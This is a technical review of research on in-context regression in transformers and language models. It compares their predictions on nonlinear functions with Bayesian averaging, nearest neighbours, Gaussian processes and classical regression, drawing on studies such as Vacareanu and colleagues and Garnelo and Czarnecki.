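The shares πₘ are a softmax of the negative squared errors. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) state this formula for a set of linear functions in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, but it also holds for nonlinear functions.

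Take six candidate waves sin ωx and the same five examples of sin x, with σ = 0.5:

| Candidate ω | Sum of squared errors | Share | Value at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.64 | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 96.8% | −0.28 |
| 1.5 | 2.09 | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 6.01 | under 0.1% | −0.54 |
| 2.5 | 4.23 | under 0.1% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.7% | −0.75 |

The weighted average at x = 6 is −0.28, where kernel smoothing gave −0.76.

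The loss is nonconvex in ω. Gradient descent with small steps from a guess of ω = 3 would never reach ω = 1, because the error is higher at 2 than at 3. A network could instead score all the candidate values of ω in parallel, without a starting guess, as in the astronomers' grid search. The small network inside a layer can calculate each candidate's error at each example, one attention layer can average these errors over the examples, and later layers can turn the averages into shares. Scoring more candidates requires a wider network but no extra layers.

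An unknown height and shift need not enlarge the stock. If both weights on sin ωx and cos ωx come from a normal distribution with variance s², each frequency has its own kernel, s²cos(ω(x − x′)), and the Gaussian-process formula gives its prediction. With C for K + σ²I, the score that goes into the softmax is

−½yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C

where det C is the determinant of the table. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second corrects for families flexible enough to fit almost anything. The whole prediction is then a fixed calculation for each frequency and a sum over frequencies.

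This method is limited by the number of candidates the model can hold. For frequencies between 0 and 10 and inputs spread over a range of length 10, a hundred candidate frequencies spaced 0.1 apart leave at most about 2% of a wave's variance unexplained. Fitting two waves at once would need about 5,000 pairs. A network with many free inner weights, or a hidden direction among many inputs, would need more candidates than any model could hold. The slow method of Song and colleagues tries a dense set of directions, so it takes exponential time.

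Recall is the extreme case, in which one formula in the stock gets all the weight. Garg and colleagues mention the possibility that language models simply look up tasks they know from training. A model might recognize the formula from the prompt before any fitting begins. In Friedman #2, for example, it could do so from the unusual combination of input ranges, even without the outputs.

### Do trained transformers average in this way?

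Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tested the averaging account on mixtures of families. For several families the best prediction is

ŷ = β₁ŷ₁ + … + βₘŷₘ

where each ŷᵢ is the best prediction within one family and βᵢ the probability of that family given the prompt. In one test, all the functions were linear with ten inputs, and the first weight was either 3 or −3, with equal chance. Panwar and colleagues worked out the weights that the transformer's predictions implied, and these were almost identical to the exact average at every prompt length. They conclude that a model need not identify the family first and then solve the problem, since the formula does both at once.

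They also trained transformers on Fourier series, which are weighted sums of a constant, sines and cosines. With ten fixed frequencies there are 21 weights to find, so the functions are linear in the parameters and the best prediction has the Gaussian-process formula, with the kernel

K(x, x′) = 1 + Σ cos(nπ(x − x′)/L), for n from 1 to 10

where the inputs run from −L to L. The transformers matched the exact average or strong substitutes for it. When training covered all ten frequencies equally, the model showed no preference among them in short prompts. When lower frequencies were more common in training, it preferred those, and when higher ones were more common, it preferred the higher ones. A model that prefers smooth curves may therefore have learned this from its data, and the preference is not evidence of a particular fitting method.

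Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) varied the frequencies in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, making their experiment one of the closest to a truly nonconvex task. They trained a 12-layer transformer on straight lines through the origin and on cosines β·cos(2πωx), where β and ω were both unknown and ω averaged 1. In the cases they plotted, the model identified which family the examples came from and made accurate predictions for that family. About sixty candidate frequencies, spaced 0.05 apart, would be enough to fit nearly every cosine in the training data to within 2.5% of its variance.

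Yadlowsky and colleagues report that the model's performance fell sharply as frequencies became very rare in the training data, which is where such a stock would run out. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 made up only about 100 of a billion training examples. But this failure is also consistent with an iterative search. The inputs followed a normal distribution, which makes the loss almost perfectly flat far from the true frequency, so gradient descent from a typical starting guess would fail at these frequencies too.

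Their other failure is more informative. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine, the model's predictions became erratic unless one of the two clearly dominated. A program that fitted the slope, height and frequency together could fit such a sum without special difficulty, but a stock of only pure lines and pure cosines contains no function that fits. The training data also had no noise, so these examples are impossible under the training distribution, and the averaging formula is undefined for them. This suggests that the model chooses among families it learned in training rather than adjusting parameters freely until the error is small.

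### Can a fixed stock explain success on new functions?

Defenders of internal optimisation can reply that trained transformers must do more than choose among stored functions, because they often succeed on functions outside that set.

The model that Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions does not make its predictions by recalling individual functions from training. Its training included 32 million functions, each defined by a list of weights. Using the closest of these to predict a new function would give an error of about 0.2, but the model's error with 40 examples was below 0.001. Its error was similarly low when training used only 10,000 different functions, the closest of which would give an error of about 0.5.

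Raventós and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on noisy linear functions with eight inputs, varying the number of different functions in training from a few to about a million. With up to about 64 functions, the model's predictions resembled the average over exactly those functions, and it did badly on new ones. With more, it began to beat that average on new functions. They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, further training on the same functions moved the model's predictions towards the average over the training functions. Above it, further training moved them towards ridge regression, the best rule for all linear functions with normally distributed weights.

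Above the threshold, the model's training loss is higher than it would have been if the model had memorized the stored functions. The model also predicted better than an average in which each stored function was replaced by a range of similar ones, so imperfect memory does not explain the result. When the number of inputs rose from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, although the number of functions needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

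Models with diverse training therefore cannot be relying on a literal list of functions. Ridge regression replaced the list, and it has a closed form, the Gaussian-process formula with the dot product as its kernel. Success on a new function shows that the model has learned a rule for the whole family, and that rule may be a formula.

The reply is stronger when the formula exists but has too many terms to compute. Panwar and colleagues tested this with functions built from products of two inputs. Ten inputs give 55 such products, counting squares, and each family of functions used ten of them, so there are about 29 billion possible families. They trained models on 10 to 5,000 of these. Models trained on few families did badly on new ones, but those trained on many did almost as well on new families as on old ones. They also approached the accuracy of Lasso, which fits all 55 weights and penalises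 their size so that most become zero. No network could list 29 billion families, so the model needs a method that takes less computation.

Lasso itself has no general closed form. As Garg and colleagues point out, software minimises its loss iteratively, and yet their transformer nearly matched it in one forward pass on functions that used only 3 of 20 inputs:

| Examples | Transformer | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
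| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Here an exact average over the 1,140 possible choices of three inputs would predict perfectly from four examples onward, because without noise only the right choice fits four points. The transformer's predictions were still far from perfect with five examples, so it was not computing the exact average. A reasonable guess is that it took a few steps of an iterative method to minimize the Lasso loss. Because that loss is convex, this would be evidence only for the kind of iteration that transformers had already learned on linear functions.

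Panwar and colleagues try to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that gradient descent may be the best approximation to the exact average that a network of limited size can compute. If so, finding gradient steps inside a small model would not be evidence against the averaging account, which describes what the model computes but not how. This remains a hypothesis, and they support it mainly with earlier results on other networks.

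Transformers generalise much less well to new kinds of function. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one transformer on single waves, such as multiples of sin x or cos 2x, and another on single waves plus one type of sum, sin x with sin 2x. They tested both on all the sums of four basic waves. With 31 to 40 examples, the mean squared error was 0.049 for the first model and 0.0015 for the second, although most of the sums were new to both.

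Training on one type of sum was enough to change the rule the model had learned. All these sums are linear in the same four columns, so a model that fits the columns together can predict any of them. Predictions improved less for products of waves. Nested functions, such as the sine of a cosine, remained hard even after training on four such combinations, which reduced the error only from 0.033 to 0.016. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3, a pretrained language model, on function fitting.

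## How well do pretrained language models fit nonlinear functions from a prompt?

The strongest language models of early 2024 could predict several smooth nonlinear functions from 50 examples about as well as standard regression software on its default settings. They did worse than plain linear regression on functions generated by random neural networks. The functions they predicted best don't require a search for hidden parameters. Later studies found that irrelevant details of the prompt can change the predictions considerably.

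### Early trials with GPT-3

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, gave GPT-3 up to five points on a noisy straight line, one at a time, and asked it to predict the next output. They had noticed that GPT-3 tends to predict increasing functions with positive values, so they chose lines with slopes around −2 and intercepts around −100. The predictions improved with each point and matched those of Bayesian linear regression, which starts from assumed ranges for the weights. Matching them was easy if the assumed range, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, also applied to the intercept, because the true intercepts were far outside it. After two such tasks in the same prompt, GPT-3's first predictions for a new task were of decreasing functions. They report a similar improvement for a quadratic function.

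They also cite an earlier, informal trial in which GPT-3 often matched classical methods on small classification and regression tasks. On two noisy parabolas, GPT-3 predicted reasonably well within the range of the examples, but outside that range it did well on one and badly on the other.

### Twelve models against standard software

Vacareanu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and six models with public weights, including Llama 2 70B and DBRX. For each function, they generated 100 datasets from different random seeds. Each dataset contained 50 examples and one query, so every average is taken over 100 predictions.

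The classical methods received the same examples as the language models. They included linear regression with and without products of the inputs, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They also included random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. All ran with scikit-learn's default settings. Vacareanu and colleagues also included crude rules as weaker baselines, such as always predicting the average of the known outputs.

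The ten nonlinear datasets were the three Friedman functions, five new functions called Original #1 to #5, and two sets of outputs from randomly initialised networks. The table gives average ranks (1 is best) among about fifty methods and settings.

| Method | Friedman functions | New functions | Random networks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 8.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
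| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 7.4 | 21.5 | 9.7 |
| Linear regression with products | 3.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| Random forest | 14.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| DBRX | 15.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 17.2 |
| Linear regression | 16.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 19.7 |
| Nearest neighbours (five) | 27.3 | 23.6 | 11.0 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 28.7 | 32.8 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Always the average | 43.0 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 36.7 |

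Only some of the language models predicted nonlinear functions well. Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank on the nonlinear datasets, even though nobody trained it for regression. Llama 2 70B ranked only slightly better than a rule that ignores the query.

### How large were the errors?

Ranks don't show how far off a prediction was. Vacareanu and colleagues give the mean absolute error, which is the average size of a miss, for three models on the Friedman functions. They ran each model with the usual prompt and with a prompt that named the function:

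| Model and prompt | Friedman #1 | Friedman #2 | Friedman #3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, no name | 2.00 | 6.4 | 0.070 |
| Claude 3 Opus, function named | 1.93 | 5.4 | 0.074 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, no name | 2.19 | 5.4 | 0.088 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, function named | 2.12 | 11.3 | 0.095 |
| GPT-4, no name | 2.80 | 32.8 | 0.102 |
| GPT-4, function named | 2.82 | 39.1 | 0.089 |

On Friedman #1, always predicting the mean would miss by about 4, and Claude 3 Opus's error was half that. On Friedman #2, where outputs average about 480, a weighted sum of x₂ and x₃ would miss by about 100, and the product x₂x₃ alone by 8 or 9. Even the exact formula would miss by about 2, because the prompt rounds x₃ to two decimals. When the prompt didn't name the function, the two Claude models were somewhat more accurate than the product x₂x₃. Among the classical methods, only linear regression with product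 terms beat Claude 3 Opus on Friedman #2.

GPT-4's error of 32.8 on Friedman #2 is well below 100, so its predictions must also reflect the product to some extent. The standard deviation of its errors was 66, twice their average, which suggests that a few were very large. Language models may be prone to such errors. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) notes that number tokens and the usual training loss do not directly encode numerical distance. One wrong leading digit can put an answer off by hundreds.

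Each average covers only 100 queries, so one large miss can change it substantially, and small differences between methods mean little. For example, naming the function seemed to double Claude 3 Sonnet's error on Friedman #2, but Vacareanu and colleagues traced most of the increase to a single miss of more than 300.

### What the default settings did to the baselines

Default settings hurt the performance of several classical baselines, although Vacareanu and colleagues call these baselines very strong because software developers have refined the defaults over many years.

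Nearest neighbours, for example, depends on how one measures distance. In Friedman #2, x₂ has a far wider range than x₃, so the ordinary distance between two raw inputs depends mostly on x₂ and hardly at all on x₃, even though x₃ matters about as much to the output. Rescaling the inputs is a routine remedy, but the default method doesn't include it.

Kernel ridge regression, which uses the Gaussian-process formula from the previous section, had an average rank of 29.7 on the nonlinear datasets. However, its default kernel in scikit-learn is the dot product, which can fit only linear functions, so this rank doesn't measure how well the method works with a kernel suited to curves.

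The small neural networks are the baselines that fit by gradient-based iteration. On the Friedman functions, their average ranks ranged from about 22 to 31, probably in part because raw inputs of such different sizes give a badly conditioned loss. On the outputs of random networks, the widest one ranked first both times. An iterative method can do better or worse than a language model depending on its settings and the data, so a language model's rank against these networks doesn't show whether the model iterates internally.

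### Why Original #1 is easier than it looks

The language models' most striking success was on Original #1:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), with x between 0 and 100

Eight of the ten best methods were language models, and Claude 3 Opus ranked first. DBRX beat every classical method.

Fitting the two frequencies is a nonconvex problem, but neither wave completes more than three cycles over the range. Fifty random inputs lie about 2 units apart on average, so each cycle of the faster wave contains about 17 examples. A predictor can find the two examples on either side of the query and draw a straight line between them. The typical error of this rule is the curvature of the function times the product of the distances to the two neighbours, divided by two:

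½ × 0.25 × 4 ≈ 0.5

The outputs run from about 10 to 110, so an error of half a unit is small. Copying the output of the nearest example would give an error of about 1.6. Kernel ridge regression with a smooth kernel of suitable width should be almost exact, since the data have no noise.

One published prediction is consistent with this. For the input 31.34, the true output is 30.86, and Claude 3 Opus answered 30.91 when it gave only a number. The function is nearly straight there, and interpolation between neighbours 2 units away on each side would miss by about 0.2. When Claude 3 Opus was allowed to explain its answer, it wrote that the data looked linear, fitted a line and answered 40.69, which was much less accurate.

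Vacareanu and colleagues tried to rule out nearest neighbours as the explanation by comparing the language models with 70 versions of the method, which combined seven numbers of neighbours, two weightings and five distance measures. On every dataset in this comparison except Friedman #1, the nine best methods were all language models. Vacareanu and colleagues conclude that the models might use something more complex than nearest neighbours. On Original #1, however, drawing a straight line between two neighbours would count as more complex. The versions tested average the neighbours' outputs whether or not the neighbours lie on opposite sides of the query, so they are less accurate than a straight line.

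StripedHyena, a small language model that doesn't use the standard transformer design, generally did worse than some of the crude rules. Original #1 was a notable exception, and Vacareanu and colleagues remark that nearest-neighbour approaches work well on this function.

### Where the language models did worse

The new functions also include one with many cycles. Original #4 is

y = (x₂/10) sin x₁ + (x₁/10) cos x₂ + (√x₁ · log x₂)/(√x₂ · log x₁)

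with both inputs between 2 and 100. Each wave completes more than 15 cycles, so the square of possible inputs holds about 240 combinations of one cycle with another, and the prompt has only 50 examples. Neighbouring examples give little help here, and a good prediction requires some knowledge of the formula's structure.

The published ranks suggest that the models failed on Original #4. Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 7.2 on the five new functions, with a standard deviation of 12.76. The only whole-number ranks that fit both figures are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 30. The 30th place was not on Original #1 or #2, where Claude 3 Opus beat most methods. Of the other three, Original #4 is the most plausible, since Original #3 is smooth and has no waves, and Original #5 is fairly smooth. If so, Claude 3 Opus did well on a wave it could interpolate but badly on one that requires fitting a function.

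The two datasets built from the outputs of random neural networks gave clearer evidence. Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 17 on them, and the other language models did worse. Plain linear regression, with an average rank of 10, and linear regression with products, with an average rank of 8, outperformed all the language models. Both regressions use the least-squares formula, so outperforming the language models on the same 50 examples did not require an iterative search.

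### Do more examples help?

A model that fits a function should predict it better as the prompt gets longer. Vacareanu and colleagues gave GPT-4 between 20 and 500 examples of the Friedman functions and of two others, Original #1 and Original #2, and repeated each length 20 times. Its predictions kept improving up to 500 examples. Over all lengths and functions, GPT-4 beat random forest in 92% of the comparisons, gradient boosting in 51% and linear regression with products in 40%. On Friedman #2, linear regression with products stayed ahead of GPT-4, but the gap narrowed with more examples.

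They also added up each method's errors as the number of examples grew from one, and tested which curve best fit the running total. A straight line means later predictions are no better than early ones. A square-root curve means the errors shrink, and a logarithmic curve means they shrink faster. They averaged the totals over only three runs.

| Method | Friedman #1 | Friedman #2 | Friedman #3 | Original #1 | Original #2 |
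|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | line | root | root | log | root |
| GPT-4 | line | root | root | log | root |
| Linear regression with products | root | log | log | line | log |
| Nearest neighbour | line | line | line | log | line |

Vacareanu and colleagues read the slower-growing totals as a sign that the strongest models approach the best strategy in hindsight. On Original #1, predicting from the single nearest neighbour gives the same logarithmic curve, because the distance to the nearest example shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, and errors that shrink at this rate add up to a logarithm. The improvement on the Friedman functions is more interesting, because nearest neighbours on raw inputs did not improve in this way. On Friedman #1, which has five inputs that all matter, a straight line fitted the totals best for every language model they tested.

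### Learning the function or recalling it

Vacareanu and colleagues named the function in some prompts to test whether the models were recalling the Friedman formulas. If a model had memorised Friedman #2 but failed to recognise it, the name should help. None of the nine differences between prompts with and without the name was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the name would not help a model that had already recognised the function from its unusual input ranges, and GPT-4's errors varied so much that 100 queries might be too few to detect a real effect.

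One of Claude 3 Opus's answers looks like it came from the Friedman #2 formula. Given the inputs 42.54, 851.93, 0.51 and 6.26, the model wrote out a linear regression equation and gave 436.60 as its result, but that equation gives about 3,616. (Vacareanu and colleagues give 4,071, apparently because they dropped a minus sign.) They note that 436.60 is still close to the true output, 434.54. It is even closer to 436.56, the formula's output for the rounded inputs in the prompt. We would expect a model that knew the formula or had fitted it very accurately to come this close, but the match could also be luck, since this is a single case and the average error was over 6.

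The Claude models also did well on most of the new functions. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) doubt that new formulas avoid contamination, because common expressions can closely approximate them. Their example is 10x + sin(5πx) + cos(6πx), which they say is approximately 10x. This function is Original #1 on a different scale. But the approximation is too rough to explain the results. On the original scale, it means predicting y = x, which has an average error of about 8, roughly 15 times that of interpolation.

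Their own experiments separate learning from recall more directly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B received up to 100 examples from real data on graduate admissions, insurance costs and used-car prices, in three kinds of prompt. The first named the features, such as mileage. The second called them "Feature" and a number, as Vacareanu and colleagues had done. The third kept the names but replaced the outputs with random numbers.

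With ten examples, prompts with names gave clearly better predictions than those without, and generally beat ridge regression and random forest. With 100 examples, the advantage had nearly disappeared. The random outputs made predictions worse, and more so as the prompt grew, so the models were using the outputs in the examples and relying on them more in longer prompts. Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context learning combines learning with recall in varying proportions. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) likewise treats variable names as a source of prior knowledge for numerical prediction.

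Nafar and colleagues also conjecture, from indirect evidence, that the models recognise datasets from the numbers alone. Without names, extra features helped the language models more than they helped the classical methods, whether or not the features were important. The exception was the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen. For artificial functions with fresh random inputs, a model could recognise the formula or the input ranges, but not the particular rows.

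### Sensitivity to names and order

In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested whether predictions stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect the problem. Their data were linear, with ten inputs and a little noise, which should make the task easier than any of the nonlinear tasks. They used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, and tuned the classical methods by cross-validation.

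With ten examples, renaming the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by 82% in one setting. Reversing the order of the examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, close to the 1.59 from always predicting the mean. Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order reduced this increase but did not eliminate it. Repeated runs of the same prompt varied far less, so random variation can't explain the changes. Llama-3-8B's error changed by at most about 10%.

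Changing the order of the examples or the names would not affect a least-squares fit or gradient descent on the same loss, because that loss is a sum over the examples and contains no names. Sensitivity to order alone would be compatible with taking gradient steps on one example at a time, since the last steps then have more influence. Sensitivity to names is harder to reconcile with any fitting procedure that uses only the numbers. Liu and colleagues also found that Llama-3-8B gave more attention to the first and last examples than to those in the middle, which may explain part of the effect of order.

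With ten normally distributed inputs, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 0.93 after 20 examples and still 0.93 after 500. Least squares would have an error of about 0.12 after 20 such examples. GPT-4o-mini is therefore not performing an effective linear fit on ten inputs, either by formula or step by step. Vacareanu and colleagues found a milder problem with Claude 3 Opus, which did worse than linear regression when five of ten inputs mattered. These results don't directly apply to stronger models or to functions with few inputs, but they show that good predictions on a few curves are not evidence of a general fitting procedure.

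### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Many current models reason before they answer, so they can fit a function iteratively in the text they write. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what they can do in a single forward pass. Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), for example, compared GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with classical methods on small datasets. The first three are reasoning models, and only a run with reasoning switched off would be comparable with the 2024 results, where models answered directly.

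In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), a Claude agent starts from a linear model, proposes nonlinear corrections, and revises them in response to criticism. The target combined two linear terms with a curved function of x₂x₅ and another of x₄². The corrections raised the share of variance explained on new data from 37% to 91%, while XGBoost, a tree-based package, reached 79%. Every correction the system kept contained both hidden nonlinear terms. The agent searched successfully over nonlinear formulas, but it did so in text, outside any single forward pass.

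Models still have difficulty with short prompts of examples. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports a test with up to 20 examples and six target functions. When the output was directly observable, the models were always right with five or more examples. When they had to infer a hidden combination of quantities, such as a ratio or an exponential, accuracy levelled off near 15%. Near misses count as wrong in an accuracy score, so this result doesn't contradict the small average errors on the Friedman functions. It suggests that models can come close to an output without finding the rule behind it.

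Two other studies from 2026 are more informative about the type of method the models use than about its accuracy. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares predictions from up to 49 examples with those of a Gaussian process. A study of Claude Opus 4.6 on tables of data, summarised by arxiviq (2026), attributes the model's failures to the number of inputs.

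## Which algorithm do the models' predictions resemble?

On tasks with one or two inputs, language models' predictions resemble those of a method that averages nearby examples. With more inputs, the predictions match none of the methods researchers have compared them with. Researchers found no clear signs of internal gradient descent in these comparisons, but most of the comparisons could not have detected it.

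Different algorithms often give the same or nearly the same predictions, which makes it hard to tell which one a model's predictions resemble. In the earlier example with five points on sin x, the Gaussian-process formula predicts 0.60 at x = 2.5, and a weighted average over six candidate waves predicts 0.59. They differ clearly only outside the range of the examples, where they give −0.15 and −0.28 at x = 6. Some pairs never differ. For example, gradient descent on a whole function, run until it converges, gives the same predictions as a kernel formula at every input. An algorithm that the researchers didn't test might also fit better than the best match they found.

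### Few inputs: signs of local averaging

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* reports tests of Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on functions drawn at random from Gaussian processes. The researchers used the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions, and the Matérn kernel with smoothness ½, which produces jagged ones. Each had a length scale of 1 or 8, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. The researchers drew 200 functions for each kernel and each number of inputs from one to four. The models received up to 49 noisy examples, with input values between 0 and 29, and had to answer with only a number.

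The researchers compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian-process regression on the same data and those of a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. The Qwen models' errors were well below those of the copying rule and approached those of the Gaussian process as the number of examples grew. The researchers conclude that the models fit complex functions and do more than retrieve earlier outputs.

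The copying rule is a weak baseline, though. According to the paper, the functions and the noise have the same variance, 0.001. Copying one neighbour also copies its noise, so the rule's average error can't fall below 0.036, the error from always predicting zero. On a slowly varying function, averaging the five nearest outputs would reduce the error to about 0.028. The lowest possible error is 0.025, because the output being predicted is itself noisy. A model that averaged a handful of neighbours would therefore also beat the copying rule and come close to the Gaussian process.

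On functions with short length scales, the models beat the Gaussian process after a few examples. No method can beat a Gaussian process with the right kernel and variances on average, so this one must have had imperfect settings, or the result was due to chance. Other model families did much worse. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion weights sometimes beat the copying rule, so given the stated variances, the smaller ones would have done better by always answering zero.

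Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) searched directly for the classical method whose predictions are closest to a language model's. Their paper, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, is the study of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned at the end of the previous section. Its tasks are classification, where the output is a category instead of a number, so the results apply to regression only by analogy.

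For two inputs, they made 20 artificial classification tasks in which the classes formed different shapes, such as stripes, spirals and checkerboards. The model received 60 labelled points and had to label a grid of 400 more. They repeated this ten times, with the grid points in a different order each time, and kept the most common label for each point. They then ran 252 classical classifiers on the same data and counted how often each one's labels matched the model's.

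The closest match to the model's predictions was a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, which agreed with them on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the nearest neighbour's label gave 91.0% agreement. Most of the disagreements were near the boundaries between regions. In the same test, the best matches for Qwen3-235B-A22B were also methods based on distance.

These scores support describing the model as broadly local, but they are too close to show which of the two methods it resembles more. The difference between 91.6% and 91.0% is about two of the 400 grid points. The scores also include easy points deep inside a region, where any competent classifier gives the same label. If all reasonable methods agreed on four fifths of the grid, an overall score of 91.6% would mean only 58% agreement on the rest, where the methods differ. The majority vote may also have made the model's predictions look more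 regular than they are in a single run.

Lin's master's thesis, *Conditional Conformal Prediction for In-Context Learning* (2026), made a similar comparison for regression with Nvidia's Nemotron-120B. On linear functions with few inputs, the model's predictions had a correlation above 0.95 with those of least squares and ridge regression. On nonlinear functions, they correlated most strongly with averages of the three to five nearest neighbours. A single method could produce both results. For example, a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel predicts almost a straight line from straight-line data and relies on nearby examples when the data curve.

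### What a kernel likelihood measures

The Qwen study also tried to find out what kind of function the models expect. Given the examples in a prompt, each kernel yields a normal distribution for the next output, with a mean and a variance v. If the model's answer is a distance r from that mean, its log-likelihood is

−½ log(2πv) − r²/(2v)

The researchers averaged this score over all the answers and took the kernel with the highest average as the best description of the model. For functions of one input, that was the Matérn kernel with smoothness ½, which favours jagged functions, and the squared exponential came last. This held for all three model sizes, whether the functions were smooth or jagged.

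The researchers point out that the score favors jagged kernels, because their distributions are broader and misses are penalized less. If the model's answer is 0.1 away from the mean under both kernels, the score is −2.97 with a standard deviation of 0.03 and 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A narrow distribution scores higher only if the answers fall very close to its mean.

The researchers checked the method on predictions from real Gaussian processes with known kernels, and it failed to recover the right kernel. Predictions made with a squared exponential kernel on smooth functions scored much higher under the jagged Matérn kernel than under their own. The researchers then added extra variance, estimated from the data, to every kernel's distribution. After this correction, the language models' answers fitted smoother kernels better in some cases, but the preference for short length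 scales remained.

A few extreme predictions can also dominate the average, because the penalty grows with the square of a prediction's distance from the mean. For the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, the average under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 8 was about −6,390 per prediction. If every prediction contributed equally, each would be about 113 standard deviations from the mean.

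With more inputs, the best-scoring kernel changed to a smoother Matérn kernel for two inputs and the squared exponential for three and four. The researchers suggest that the models are biased toward more regular functions when there are more inputs, but the four-input scores have a simpler explanation. For the 14-billion model, they were about −0.88 per prediction under the jagged kernel and −0.74 under the squared exponential. The researchers set the kernels' own variance to 1, and a normal distribution with that variance has a log-likelihood of −0.92 at its centre. So the examples seem to have provided very little information about the next output under either kernel, and the squared exponential may have scored higher only because its distribution was slightly narrower.

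Further training can change the preference too. After 2,000 training steps on smooth functions with correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score under a squared exponential with length scale 1 rose from −195 to −28 on functions of that kind. The likelihoods therefore describe one set of trained weights and are weak evidence of what transformers do in general. The researchers also tested only a few kernels. They left out periodic kernels, which would be natural candidates for waves, because including them would have made the scores harder to compare.

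### More inputs: no method on the list fits

Garnelo and Czarnecki's clearest result is that the resemblance to distance-based methods disappears as the number of inputs grows. They took artificial data with two inputs and replaced the inputs with up to 64 columns, each a random weighted sum of the original two. The columns contain the same information as the original inputs. All the classical methods, including nearest neighbours, kept their accuracy or improved, while Claude Opus 4.6 got rapidly worse. A program that computed distances over all the columns would not fail this way, so the model can't always be running an accurate nearest-neighbour search.

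They also tested simpler explanations on real data. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at once made a difference. When they added the answer as one of up to 60 columns, the model found and copied it almost perfectly, so it can read a wide table.

Some of the original 19 data sets were unsuitable because the model had already learned them in training. To find these, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one category from the prompt and asked for predictions on the removed rows. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot predict the missing category, and every classical method scored zero. The language model predicted it almost perfectly for two famous data sets, on irises and breast cancer. Garnelo and Czarnecki also dropped four data sets that no classical method could learn, which left eleven for the main analysis.

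On these tables, the closest of the 252 classical methods agreed with the model on 64.8% of predictions, and the 30 closest all fell between 64.0% and 64.8%. The model's accuracy was about 64%, so it agreed with its closest match about as often as with the correct labels. Much of that agreement may come from cases that both got right.

Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested whether the model might be an ordinary classifier that guesses more often as the number of inputs grows. For each classical method, they replaced a share of its predictions with the most common category and tuned how that share changed with the number of inputs. This raised agreement with the model's predictions by at most 0.64 percentage points. The test covers only one kind of guessing, and they leave open the possibility that the model guesses in a more structured way.

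Lin found the same pattern in regression. On linear functions with five or more inputs, no method on the list explained more than 35% of the variance in Nemotron-120B's predictions. Adding three irrelevant inputs hardly affected least squares or ridge regression. With one relevant input, the language model's accuracy held up as well as ridge regression's, but with two or more it fell further than that of nearest neighbours. Neither the least-squares formula nor gradient descent run to convergence would behave this way.

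The Qwen study's errors hardly changed between one and four inputs, which seems to contradict this but doesn't show that a model copes with more inputs. On these functions, always answering zero gives an error of 0.036 for any number of inputs, and with a length scale of 1, four-input examples lie too far apart for any method to do much better.

These results aren't evidence of an iterative search, because a failure to match 252 methods doesn't favour any particular method outside the list. They also don't show what a model computes in a single forward pass, because the prompt for the real tables asked the model to analyse the data first and allowed it thousands of tokens of text. The paper recommends models built for tables, and Garnelo works at Fundamental Technologies, which develops one.

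### The rules the model wrote down

One shortcut is to ask the model how it makes its predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki did this for the 20 tasks with two inputs, this time with 160 labelled points and 40 to predict. Claude Opus 4.6 had to return its predictions, an explanation of its rule in words, and the same rule as a line of code. The researchers ran the code to draw the boundary that the stated rule implied.

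| Predictions fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 |
| yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | 10 |

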